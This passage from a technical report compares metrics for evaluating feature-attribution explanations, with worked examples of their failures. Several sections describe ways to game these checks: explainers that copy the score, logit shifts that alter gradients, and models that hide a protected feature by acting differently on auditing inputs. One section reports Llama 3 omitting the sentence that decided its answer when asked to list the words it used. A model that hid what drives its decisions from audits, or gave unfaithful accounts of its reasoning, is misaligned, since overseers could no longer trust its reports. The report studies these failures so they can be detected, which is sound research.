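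Sorting the networks by accuracy also complicates the causal interpretation. The hyperparameters were independent across the whole collection, but they may not be within an accuracy group. If a high learning rate works well only with one optimiser, nearly all the top networks with a high learning rate will use that optimiser, and the effects of the two will be mixed together again. Karimi and colleagues say that the shuffling only approximates a formal analysis of direct and indirect effects, because the relationships may be non-linear and the predictions and maps have many dimensions.

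They also limit their conclusions to the hyperparameters and networks they studied. Those networks have three layers and about 5,000 parameters, while ResNet-18 has more than 11 million. Grad-CAM's coarse grid, for instance, comes from far fewer layers here than in the networks people normally use it on. Averaging over many networks gives precise results for this one design, but it cannot show whether those results apply to a deeper one.

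### What each method changes and what access it needs

ROS adds slight noise to the input and leaves the network unchanged. It measures the straight-line distance between logits and the relative change in attributions. As long as the network returns logits, ROS needs no more access to it than the explainer does. With 50 noisy copies per case, a test of 100 cases needs 5,000 extra maps, as many as Tan used for a single image. Slight noise keeps the inputs closer to the training data than SenC's heavy masks do, but it can't show how an explainer behaves when a large piece of evidence is removed.

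Karimi and colleagues change the network and keep the input, which avoids masked or noisy images that could be out of distribution. They use the same kernel distance for predictions and maps, and the comparison itself doesn't look inside the networks. However, the method needs a large set of trained networks with known hyperparameters. Their 30,000 small networks were already available, but a hospital that bought one large diagnostic network could not produce even a hundred retrained versions without the training data and procedure. GEF is distinctive for how it measures distance rather than for what it changes. ROS and ordinary correlations rely on distances that ignore how the network bends the space between inputs and outputs, and GEF's geometric correction addresses this weakness.

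The framework of Shanklin and colleagues covers tests that assess a fixed model through its responses to different inputs. They note that tests that intervene on the model, such as ROAR, need additional structure. The causal analysis intervenes on the model, so it falls outside the framework. ROS keeps the model fixed but doesn't fit either, because it requires a second explanation for every altered input, while tests in the framework use the model's scores to evaluate a single explanation.

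## Correct explanations that fail and wrong explanations that pass

Consistency metrics give an explanation a higher score if it changes when the prediction changes and stays the same otherwise. A correct explanation can therefore score poorly, and one that contains no information about the features can score perfectly. The small worked examples below are original.

### A correct explanation that never changes

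The linear model f = 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₄ has the gradient (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) at every input. These four numbers are enough to calculate the output for any input, so the gradient describes the model completely. But masking never changes the gradient map, so SenC is undefined, or reflects only the mask counts if these are uneven.

Other measures do no better in this case. A correlation between changes in the output and changes in the map is undefined for the same reason. COSE gives the gradient no credit for pairs of inputs with different predicted classes. ROS gives the gradient a perfect score, but it would give a blank map a perfect score too.

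Input times gradient uses the same four numbers and has a SenC of 1 on this model. It measures how much each input contributed to the output, whereas the gradient measures the output's local sensitivity to each input. Suppose x₂ is a loan applicant's savings, and this applicant has none. The gradient for x₂ is correctly 0.3, because one more unit of savings would raise the score by that much. Input times gradient is also correct in giving 0, because savings contributed nothing to the score the applicant received.

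*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes DeepLift and LRP as computing a "discrete gradient", the average slope between a reference point and the input. For f = x² at x = 3, with a reference point of 0, the gradient is 6 and the discrete gradient is 3. Multiplying the discrete gradient by the input's distance from the reference point gives a contribution of 3 × 3 = 9. In a linear model, both gradients are constant, so the attribution map responds to masking only because the explainer multiplies the slope by this distance.

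Contributions normally have to change with the output because of completeness, the property that attributions add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) generalises this property in its Sensitivity-n measure. If the output changes and the baseline stays fixed, the sum changes, so at least one attribution must change, but their order can stay the same. For example, halving all four inputs of the linear model halves the output and every contribution, but the Spearman correlation between the two maps is still 1.

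Consistency is therefore a reasonable requirement for contributions but a poor one for sensitivities. A better test of a sensitivity map is to raise each feature slightly at several inputs and compare the resulting slope of the output with the map. For example, if a mask has set x₃ to 0, raising x₃ to 0.1 raises the linear model's output by 0.02. The slope is 0.2, which matches the gradient. This test needs only black-box access. For a nonlinear model such as x², the map must also change when the slope does in order to pass.

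Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to benchmarks that treat a linear model's coefficients as the correct explanation for every input. They argue that this rewards one global explanation when people want local ones. The objection is sound for contributions, since an applicant without savings needs a different explanation from one with plenty, but not for sensitivities, which are the same for every input to a linear model.

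### An explainer that copies the score

The next explainer ignores the features altogether. It takes the model's score and looks up a map in a fixed list.

| Model's score | Map for features 1 to 4 | Spearman correlation with the original map |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (original input) | (1, 2, 3, 4) | 1 |
| 0.7 | (2, 1, 3, 4) | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | (2, 1, 4, 3) | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | (3, 1, 2, 4) | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | (3, 2, 1, 4) | 0.2 |
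| 0.3 | (3, 1, 4, 2) | 0 |

With the same linear model and six masks as before, the prediction map is (1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2) and the explanation map is (1.8, 1.4, 1.0, 0.6). Both maps rank the features in the same order, so SenC is 1, but for the original input this explainer gives the highest attribution to feature 4, which matters least. The columns of the list can be reordered in 24 ways, with the same reordering applied to every row. Each gives an explainer that ranks the features differently for the original input and still has a SenC of 1.

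The trick doesn't depend on this model. Among the masked inputs, the correlation falls by 0.2 for every 0.1 drop in the score. Whenever the correlation falls linearly with the score, both sensitivity maps rank the features in the same order, provided that the masks keep every feature equally often and never raise the score above the original. On photographs, such an explainer would return the same heatmap for any two pictures with a "bird" score of 0.9, wherever the bird was.

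COSE is even easier to game. An explainer could return an all-white map for "crow" and an all-black one for "raven". Maps for the same class would then have an SSIM of 1 and maps for different classes an SSIM of almost 0, so COSE would be almost 100%. COSE's geometric transformations would not expose this, because a blank map stays the same when it is flipped or rotated back into place. Rescaling each map to the full range of brightness would rule out blank maps, but not two patterns of concentric rings, which also stay the same when flipped or rotated.

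Karimi and colleagues use as their ideal an explainer called Identity, which returns the prediction itself. They acknowledge that it is useless to people because it tells them only what they already know. Distance from Identity is therefore a poor measure of error, because attaching a copy of the prediction to any attribution map would bring the map closer to the ideal without improving any of the attributions.

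Karimi and colleagues say their measure assesses only how much of an explanation concerns the prediction, and that a good result neither implies nor follows from qualities such as intelligibility or transparency. On that reading, the measure can be used to pick out low-scoring explanations for closer inspection, but not to endorse high-scoring ones.

### Explanations that encode the prediction

Explainers can also learn to copy the prediction without anyone intending it. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied explainers that train two networks together. A selector picks a few features from each input, and a predictor has to identify the class from those features alone. The two networks can develop a code in which the choice of features conveys the class. On MNIST, an explainer called L2X picked a single pixel from each digit, and its predictor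 was 96.0% accurate. A pixel's position can identify the digit even though its brightness cannot, because a selector that recognises a 7 can pick the same pixel for every 7. Jethani and colleagues proved that one feature is enough for such a code if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes.

EVAL-X, a test by Jethani and colleagues, trains a separate evaluator on inputs with about half the features hidden at random. The evaluator is not trained on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn a code that links those choices to the class. It then predicts the class from the features the selector picked. With L2X's selections, accuracy fell to 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On chest X-rays with two possible labels, it fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. With REAL-X, an explainer the same group designed to prevent such codes, accuracy fell only from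 93.8% to 86.7% on MNIST.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. It applies to explanations that select some features and show their values. Let v be the selected features, a their values and y the label, and let E be 1 if the explainer selects v and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, for explanations that occur with positive probability,

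y depends on E, given that the features in v have the values a

In other words, the choice of features reveals something about the label that their values do not.

One example from Puli and colleagues has three inputs, a, b and c, each a fair coin toss. If c is 1, the label equals a with 90% probability, and if c is 0, it equals b with 90% probability. The explainer shows only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0. When a is 1, that value alone gives a 0.7 probability that the label is 1, because c could be 0 or 1. But a reader who knows how the explainer selects inputs can infer from seeing a that c is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9. The explanation therefore depends on c without showing it. Puli and colleagues also give a medical example, in which a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better predictor of death. An explanation that shows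 only the scan leaves out the blood test result that made the scan the better predictor.

EVAL-X catches some but not all such cases. Puli and colleagues proved that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but an encoding explanation can still beat an honest one when neither is optimal. Their own test, STRIPE-X, therefore subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · I(E; y | values of v)

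Here EVAL-X is the average log-probability of the label given the selected values. I is the mutual information between the choice of features and the label once the values are known, averaged over explanations. It is zero only if the explanation does not encode. The weight α is 20 in the experiments.

In one experiment, a colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label "cat" or "dog". An encoding explanation, which showed the deciding picture but hid the colour, scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, better than the −0.61 for an explanation that always showed the same picture. STRIPE-X reversed the order, with −0.87 for the encoding explanation and −0.61 for the other. ROAR gave the encoding explanation the same score as the best explanation, which showed both the colour and the deciding picture.

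Puli and colleagues found the same fault in a language model's explanations of text. They gave Llama 3 film reviews that used one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film, followed by a sentence that either left the adjectives alone or told the reader to swap them. They then asked the model for every word it had based its answer on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

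Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) report in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that two simple ways of encoding the label achieve optimal EVAL-X scores. This seems to contradict the proof by Puli and colleagues, probably because the two papers score the evaluator differently. Hsia and colleagues examine measures such as accuracy, which an explainer can maximise by showing any word that makes the evaluator predict the right class, such as "terrible" from a sentence about the weather. The proof concerns exact log-probabilities, which are a stricter criterion.

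The definition covers selections of features, but one can apply it to a graded attribution map by keeping only the top features. The explainer that copies the score would then be encoding, because its choice of top features partly reveals the score. The same dependence on the score improves the explainer's SenC.

An encoding explanation can still be correct. For f = max(x₁, x₂), with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gradient correctly selects the larger input. If x₁ is 0.6, its value alone gives a 60% chance that the output is also 0.6. Knowing that the gradient selected x₁ makes this certain, so the explanation is encoding even though it is correct. STRIPE-X penalises an explanation for leaving out any feature that influenced the selection, which is a stricter standard than a sensitivity map is meant to meet.

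### Changing the gradients without changing the probabilities

A network's designer can alter a gradient map without changing any prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the softmax function, which turns a classifier's logits h into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σ exp(hⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(g(x)), so the probabilities stay the same at every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g. If g is 50 times the brightness of a corner pixel, the gradient of the "crow" logit rises by 50 at that pixel, although the pixel's effect on the probabilities has not changed.

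SenC measures the network's confidence, so its prediction map is the same with and without g, but the explanation map can differ. With the corner pixel, input times gradient responds to a region that may not affect the prediction, and the score would probably fall. But a dishonest designer could choose g to raise the score. For any finite set of images, there is a smooth g that gives the logit any desired gradient at each image. A designer who knew the masked images in advance could therefore make the plain gradient return the score-copying maps from the table, and SenC would be 1. A metric computed only from probabilities and maps could not detect the change.

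The altered maps accurately describe the logit and are misleading only if the user takes them as explanations of the probability. One remedy is to explain a quantity that g cannot affect, such as the difference between two logits or the loss, which is the error that training minimises. But Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a ripple, ε · sin(mx), to the loss changes it by at most ε but can change its gradient by up to m · ε per feature. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the gradient can change by up to 10 per feature, even though the ripple is too small to affect any decision.

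Metrics that use logits are easier to manipulate. In the earlier ROS example, slight noise moved the logits by a distance of 0.5, and the ratio was 0.45. If g is 10 higher for the noisy image, the distance becomes about 14. A map that explains the probability is unaffected by g, so its ratio falls to about 0.016. The explainer looks 28 times more stable, although the probabilities and maps are the same. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that tests that alter pixels measure changes in probability or accuracy, never in logits.

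### AXE and explanations that hide a protected feature

Rawal and colleagues avoid altered inputs altogether. They propose three principles for metrics that evaluate explanations:

- Local contextualization: a metric should not always prefer the same explanation for different inputs.
- Model relativism: it should not always prefer the same explanation for different models.
- On-manifold evaluation: the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs should not affect the score of an explanation for a realistic one.

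SenC satisfies local contextualization and model relativism, but its masked images violate on-manifold evaluation. COSE comes closer to satisfying on-manifold evaluation because its altered photographs resemble the training data.

The researchers' own metric, AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation), tests whether the top-ranked features are enough to predict the model's decision. For each input, it keeps the n features with the largest attributions and finds the k nearest data points using only those features. It then predicts the model's decision for the input from the model's decisions for these neighbours. The score is the fraction of inputs for which this prediction is correct.

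Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever x₁ is positive, and the data form four equal clusters around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). If an explanation ranks x₁ first, an input's neighbours along x₁ nearly all have the same decision, and AXE is about 1. If it ranks x₂ first, the neighbours along x₂ are a mixture of "yes" and "no", and AXE is about 0.5. AXE therefore does not penalise a correct explanation for being the same for every input.

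Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on a deception that Slack and colleagues devised. A model uses a protected feature, such as race or gender, to make decisions about real people, but switches to a harmless "foil" feature when it detects the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. The explainer then reports the foil as most important. The test used ten such models, built on one credit dataset and two criminal justice datasets, and compared explanations that ranked the protected feature first with ones that ranked a foil first.

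AXE preferred the correct explanations in all ten cases. For one credit model, it scored them 1.000 and the incorrect one 0.680. Two fidelity measures, PGI and PGU, failed in three and seven cases respectively. They alter the features an explanation ranks highest or lowest and record how far the output moves. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* reports the same comparison and explains that the manipulated models use the protected feature for every realistic input and differ from the original model only on other inputs. Rawal and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand, each with a single important feature, so the test shows that AXE can identify the right top feature but not that it can detect subtler errors in a full set of attributions.

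They did not test a consistency metric, but a small example suggests that SenC would also fail to detect the manipulation. Suppose the model outputs x₁, the protected feature, for real people and x₂, the foil, for any masked input. At (1, 1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the exact SHAP values are (0, 1, 0, 0), which give all the credit to the foil. The usual six masks give the prediction map (1, 3, 1, 1), because the output stays at 1 only when a mask keeps x₂. If the correlation with an all-zero map counts as 0, the explanation map is also (1, 3, 1, 1), so the manipulated explanation has a SenC of 1. An explainer that revealed the protected feature by returning (x₁, 0, 0, 0) would have the explanation map (3, 1, 1, 1) and a SenC of −0.33.

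So SenC gives the deceptive explanation the better score. Comparing pairs of real applicants could expose the deception. For a real applicant with the features (0, 1, 1, 1), the output is 0, and the SHAP values are (−0.25, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25). The decision has reversed, but the features rank in the same order, with the foil first. A consistency test that used such pairs instead of masks would penalize the explainer for this.

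### Which other checks catch these errors

Defenders of consistency metrics can reply, as Tan does, that each metric covers only one property of an explanation. Karimi and colleagues likewise urge practitioners to review other evidence before trusting an explanation. Other measures help with the linear model, where the constant gradient has a perfect infidelity of 0. They may also reveal the wrong explanations, depending on the error.

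| Error | Where it can pass | A check that catches it | A check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map copies the score | SenC | Deletion | Robustness, if the map changes slowly with the score |
| Each class has one blank map | COSE | Infidelity | Robustness, as long as the class stays the same |
| The attributions are right but attached to the wrong features | SenC | Deletion | Robustness |
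| The position of a pixel encodes the class | Accuracy of a predictor trained with the selector | EVAL-X | Accuracy of a new predictor trained on the same selections |
| The selection hides a deciding feature | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X | ROAR |
| A shared function alters the logit gradients | SenC, if the designer knows the test images | Fidelity measured on probabilities | Fidelity measured on logits |
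| The model behaves differently on artificial inputs | SenC | AXE | Fidelity measured with masks |

The explainer that copies the score has a deletion score of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the correct order (lower is better). One of its 24 versions happens to have the correct order for this input, so a tester would need further inputs with other important features to detect all 24.

Combining fidelity with consistency does not help against the manipulated model, because both rely on masks. Removing the foil lowers the model's output from 1 to 0, while removing the protected feature leaves it at 1, so the wrong explanation also scores better on a deletion test. Hsia and colleagues inflated such scores by wrapping a text classifier in a program that recognises shortened texts and changes the confidence accordingly. On film reviews, this raised one fidelity score for attention-based explanations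 from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for the original reviews. With the wrapper, randomly highlighted words had a combined fidelity score of 0.77, compared with 0.37 for the best explainer without it.

That trick doesn't work on AXE, which uses only real data, but AXE can give a high score to an explanation that picks a feature correlated with the one the model uses. In tests on the Communities and Crime data, explanations that ranked neither the protected feature nor a foil first still scored about 0.79, compared with about 0.53 on COMPAS, the other criminal-justice dataset. Correlated features may explain the higher score, or one decision may be much more common than the other. For a model that doesn't use the trick, masking each feature separately would show which of two correlated features it uses.

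Neither AXE nor the masks would detect a manipulated model whose foil exactly duplicates the protected feature in the real data. The AXE score would be the same whichever feature was ranked first, and the masks would point to the foil. Comparing pairs of real people would not help, because the two features would always change together. An investigator would have to look inside the model to find out which one it used.

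## How the metrics themselves can be tested

The faults described in the last section appeared in small models whose correct attributions are easy to work out. Researchers can require a metric to pass tests on such models before relying on it for photographs. Other tests, which do not need correct attributions, apply the metric to meaningless maps, repeat the measurement under new conditions, or check whether expected relations hold between results. Most published tests concern fidelity and robustness measures, so the calculations below that apply them to SenC and COSE are original to this report.

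### Models with known answers

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) built sets of explanations whose order of quality they knew. They used synthetic data and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and took each feature's value times its learned weight as the correct attribution. They then shuffled a growing fraction of the explanations among the inputs, from none to all. A good metric's score should get steadily worse as that fraction grows.

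Only one of three metrics gave a score that followed the fraction of shuffled explanations. That metric alters the features in order of importance and tracks how the model's performance declines. The second compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with that of other sets, and it hardly distinguished between the sets until half of the explanations were in the wrong place. The third, PGI, adds slight noise to the top-ranked features and records how far the output moves, but its score did not follow the fraction shuffled.

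PGI's failure may be due as much to the test as to the metric. The noise is equally strong whatever a feature's value, so PGI depends on the weights, whereas the correct attributions also depend on the values. Giving an input another input's explanation changes which features PGI alters, but on average their weights are about as large as before. Correct attributions are a fair test only of metrics meant to measure the same quantity, and here they measure each feature's contribution to the output, while PGI measures the output's sensitivity to changes in the features.

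No study found so far has tested SenC, COSE or any other consistency metric in this way. Fel and colleagues came closest with ReCo, whose scores fell when they damaged the networks, but they did not know the correct maps for those networks. Tan's tests with random maps and user ratings do not show that SenC can distinguish a correct map from one that is only plausible.

The four-feature linear model illustrates what such a test might find. An explainer could multiply each input by a blend of the correct weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the reversed ones, with a fraction λ coming from the reversed weights. With the usual six masks, SenC is 1 for every λ below 0.5 and −1 for every λ above it, because it uses only the order of the attributions. At exactly 0.5, all four attributions tie and SenC is undefined. Infidelity, with one feature removed at a time, is 0.05λ², so it rises with every increase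 in λ. SenC would therefore pass a test that required only ranking the worst explainer last, but fail one that required separating slightly wrong explainers from correct ones.

The result of the test also depends on the kind of damage. If the tester attached more and more attributions to the wrong features, in the same way for every input, SenC would stay at 1. A known-answer test of a consistency metric also needs a working explainer at each level of quality, because computing the metric requires new maps for altered inputs. Barr and colleagues could shuffle a finished table instead.

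A metric that passes on a linear model may still behave differently on a deep network. The hand-built network from *AttributionLab* would suit a test of this.

### Meaningless maps

A test that takes less work is to add fake explainers to the comparison and see where they rank. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, used three: random values for each pixel, a fixed blob in the centre of the picture, and a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using the network. They used 14 metrics to rank these alongside nine real explainers, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and on 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with one.

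| Metric | Fake explainer that ranked too high |
|---|---|
| Pixel flipping (deletion) and Selectivity (deletion by patches) | Random values, with ResNet-50 |
| Monotonicity, in the version by Arya and colleagues | The blob, which came first or last depending on the dataset |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | The Sobel filter, among the best |
| Model parameter randomisation and Random logit | Random values |

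The last two metrics check whether the map changes when the network's weights or the class being explained change. Random values change every time, so they pass. No fidelity metric ranked all three fakes near the bottom for every network and dataset.

Whether a rank is too high depends on what the metric is for. Stassin and colleagues expected the blob to rank first on max-sensitivity and average sensitivity, as any constant map should, and it did. They count the Sobel filter's good Lipschitz estimate as a fault because, they argue, the filter picks up new edges when the image changes. But slight noise barely moves strong edges, so a good robustness score for an edge map is less surprising than they suggest. A tester should write down the expected rank of each fake before running the metric.

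All three fakes should get a low COSE. Random and constant maps score about 0, as calculated earlier. The Sobel filter's map depends on the image but not on the class, and it is identical for every checkpoint of the network. If its maps before and after any image change have a similarity of 0.7, and half of the class changes come from switching checkpoints, then K is 0.7, C is 0.15 and COSE is about 25%.

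SenC is more vulnerable to fake explanations. Tan reports only random maps as fakes, and a constant map like the blob gets no meaningful score. The Sobel filter is the control most worth adding. A blacked-out superpixel has no edges inside it, so masking the parts of a picture with the most edges changes the filter's map most. If the network also relies on those parts, as it may when a detailed bird stands against a plain sky, the filter could get a high SenC without using the network at all. If an explainer's average SenC does not clearly exceed the filter's, the score is not evidence that its maps contain any information about the network.

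Stassin and colleagues also varied the value that replaces removed pixels, using black, white and two kinds of random value. Selectivity ranked the explainers in nearly the same order whichever value was used, with rank correlations above 0.85. For pixel flipping and monotonicity, some of the correlations fell below 0.2. Stassin and colleagues recommend reporting fidelity results for several replacement values. This advice also applies to SenC, which blacks out pixels too.

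### Repeatability and agreement

Psychologists also lack ground truth when they test for a trait that nobody can observe directly. They first ask whether a test is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, because an unreliable test cannot be valid. In 2020 Tomsett and colleagues applied this idea to metrics for attribution maps. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* reports their finding that scores depended heavily on details such as the replacement value and the order of removal, and that metrics meant to measure the same property seemed to measure different ones. That paper extended the finding to more metrics and explainers and to eight datasets. In 2023 a group led by Anna Hedström published MetaQuantus, which also checks whether a metric's scores hold steady under minor disturbances and change under disruptive ones.

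Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, show how the reliability tests work in practice. They arranged four photographs in a square, two from the class being explained and two from other classes, and measured what share of the positive attribution fell on the right photographs. They then treated each square as a judge that ranks the explainers, and calculated how far the judges agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

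α = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

Alpha compares the disagreement among the judges with the disagreement expected from random rankings, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 for squares of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for ImageNet as a whole. With VGG11, a smaller network, it stayed below 0.6. A second test used correlations to check whether the same squares were difficult for every explainer. Most correlations were below 0.8, and the highest were for two similar dog breeds that the networks struggled to tell apart.

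A metric can be reliable without being valid. Fresz and colleagues point out that an explainer that marked a single pixel in the correct photograph would get perfect scores while giving the user almost no information. SenC has a similar problem because shared, uneven mask counts favour the same explainers on every image, which makes a wrong ranking look more reliable.

Tan reports average scores but no alpha, so it is hard to know how often the same explainer would rank highest on SenC for a new photograph. On CIFAR-10, DeepLift's average was 0.30 above Grad-CAM's. If each score varied independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.23, Grad-CAM would score higher than DeepLift on about 18% of photographs. The ranking would reverse more often for explainers whose averages were closer.

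In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (European Conference on Computer Vision, 2024), Duan, Li and colleagues reported how much a ranking of explainers changes with the setting. They ranked eight explainers in 26 test cases, built from six convolutional networks, four datasets and two orders of removal (most important pixels first, or least important first). They called two rankings strongly correlated if their Spearman correlation was above 0.8.

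| What changed | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The order of removal | 0 of 9 |

The threshold is high, since two unrelated rankings of eight explainers exceed it only about 1% of the time. The rankings are therefore related, but too weakly for a result on one network to determine which explainer to choose for another. Rong and colleagues proposed filling the holes with noisy interpolated values, but this did not help. Duan and colleagues checked four cases and found no strong correlation in any of them. However, rankings stayed almost the same between epochs 100 and 200 of training one ResNet-18 on satellite images. A developer who trains a network a little longer may not need to repeat the whole comparison, although a network trained from a new random start could still give a different result.

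Duan and colleagues combine the 26 rankings into one score for each explainer, Meta-Rank. If explainer p beats explainer q in a fraction P of the cases, the difference between their scores should be

κ_p − κ_q = log( P / (1 − P) )

Input times gradient scores highest at 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients at 2.07 and DeepLift at 1.08. The gap between the first two corresponds to Input times gradient winning about 56% of the cases, or 14 or 15 out of 26, so their order means little. All three methods multiply by the input or by its distance from a baseline. If the tests blacked out the removed pixels, a shared baseline of zero may have helped these methods, as it may have helped some explainers under SenC. Averaging over many settings would not remove this advantage if all the settings shared it.

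### Why COSE and SenC disagree about Grad-CAM

On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM outperforms the other explainers under COSE with ResNet50, but it averages 0.052 under SenC with ResNet18, which is close to random. The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | COSE | SenC |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet50 | ResNet18 |
| Change to the input | Flips, shifts, rotation, blur, brightness and similar | Blacking out about 80% of the superpixels |
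| Change to the network | Earlier training checkpoints | None in the image version |
| Output recorded | Predicted class | Confidence |
| Comparison of maps | SSIM | Spearman correlation |
| What the explainer must get right | Whether the map changes | Which regions make it change |

Grad-CAM's resolution may have differed between the networks. Daroya and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet. If they enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs to 224 pixels, as is usual for such networks, Grad-CAM's grid had 7×7 cells. In Tan's experiment, the grid had at most 4×4 cells for 20 superpixels.

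COSE's changes to the input favour Grad-CAM. A flip or a change in brightness leaves the bird in the picture, and COSE's networks had trained on such changes, so Grad-CAM's smooth blob can stay over the bird. SenC's masks remove most of the picture, and the last-layer activations that Grad-CAM uses may then respond to the masks' hard edges.

The similarity score is a less likely cause, because Grad-CAM still ranked first overall on COSE when Daroya and colleagues replaced SSIM with a correlation coefficient. But SenC uses correlation twice, and the second correlation compares the order of the regions, which COSE does not measure. A coarse map can change when it should without showing which of two neighbouring superpixels was responsible.

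The two experiments also ranked explainers against different competitors. Only Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients appear in both, and the COSE comparison did not include DeepLift, which came first under SenC.

No study found so far isolates these causes. A researcher could start by running both metrics on the same ResNet18 with the same explainers. If Grad-CAM still led under COSE and failed under SenC, the next step would be to score COSE's altered photographs by confidence instead of class. The researcher could then replace the flips and brightness changes with light masks, and see at which step Grad-CAM lost its lead. Until someone does this, the two results do not contradict each other, and neither supports a general statement about Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10.

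### Relations that should hold between results

When software engineers don't know a program's correct output, they can use metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between several outputs. For example, a program that computes sines should return the same value for x and π − x. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) applied this approach to attributions from SHAP and LIME.

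They trained 85 models of six kinds to predict house prices in California (20,640 records with 8 features) and again to predict quality ratings of red wine (1,599 wines with 11 features). From each set they kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. They then shifted individual features and checked five relations:

1. Shifting a feature with a higher attribution moves the prediction more than shifting one with a lower attribution.
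2. If two models have the same top feature, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction.
3. If two models have different top features, each model is more sensitive to its own.
4. Shifting a feature with almost no attribution changes neither the prediction nor the explanation much.
5. The effects of shifting the top two features are in the same ratio as their attributions.

The table shows how often each relation failed. For the first, it compares only the highest-ranked feature with the lowest.

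| Relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Order | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| 2. Same top feature | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| 3. Different top features | 76% | 72% | 66% | Almost never applied |
| 4. Irrelevant features | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| 5. Proportion | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The third relation has two conditions, one for each model. If each condition held half the time by chance, independently of the other, the relation would fail 75% of the time, which is close to the results for houses. Spieker and colleagues conclude that when explanations differ between equally accurate models, the difference often comes from the explainer rather than the models. The evidence is thin, though, because the relation applied to only 3% to 12% of pairs wherever they could measure it.

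LIME gave all 27 wine models the same top feature on practically every input. Counting pairs with the same top feature as successes therefore gave LIME a perfect score on the third relation, even though almost no pairs tested it. Spieker and colleagues do not determine whether one feature really dominates in all the models or LIME hides the differences between them. COSE would have the same problem on a dataset where the predicted class rarely changed, so a score should be reported with the number of comparisons it is based on.

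Spieker and colleagues stress that a failure does not prove that an explainer is wrong. The first and fourth relations suit explainers that measure sensitivity, but SHAP measures contributions, so correct SHAP values can break them. For example, if f = 2x₁ + x₂ and both features average zero, the correct SHAP values at the input (0, 1) are 0 and 1, because x₁ is at its average and contributes nothing. These values break both relations because shifting x₁ moves the output twice as far as shifting x₂ by the same amount.

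The method can also test metrics, which Spieker and colleagues did not try. A metric for attributions should get worse when someone moves the attributions to the wrong features, but SenC stays the same. A metric for explanations of probabilities should not change when someone adds the same function to every logit, but ROS changes. Splitting a channel of the network into two equivalent copies should not affect a score either, but it can affect the version of SenC that masks weights. These relations are easy to check on a real network because the tester only needs to know how the score should respond.

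### Choosing between criteria that conflict

Even metrics that pass their tests can give conflicting results because they check different claims. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for three fidelity criteria by comparing three maps for a four-feature model. The model's output is 20 at the input (1, 1, 1, 1), and removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

| Map | Infidelity, one feature removed at a time (lower is better) | Drop when only the top two features remain (lower is better) | Drop when the top two features are removed (higher is better) |
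|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map is the best by one criterion, and any two criteria rank some pair of maps in opposite orders. There is no sampling error, and the model is well behaved in that adding a feature never lowers its output. The first criterion measures what each feature is worth by itself, the second whether the top two features are enough to support the prediction, and the third how much the prediction depends on those two. Readers can't tell from an attribution map alone which of these it is meant to show.

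Shanklin and colleagues argue that no experiment can find a single correct criterion, so whoever chooses one has to justify it from the explanation's form, governing rules and purpose. They apply this argument to the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons listed in these notices with Shapley values, measured against an approved reference applicant.

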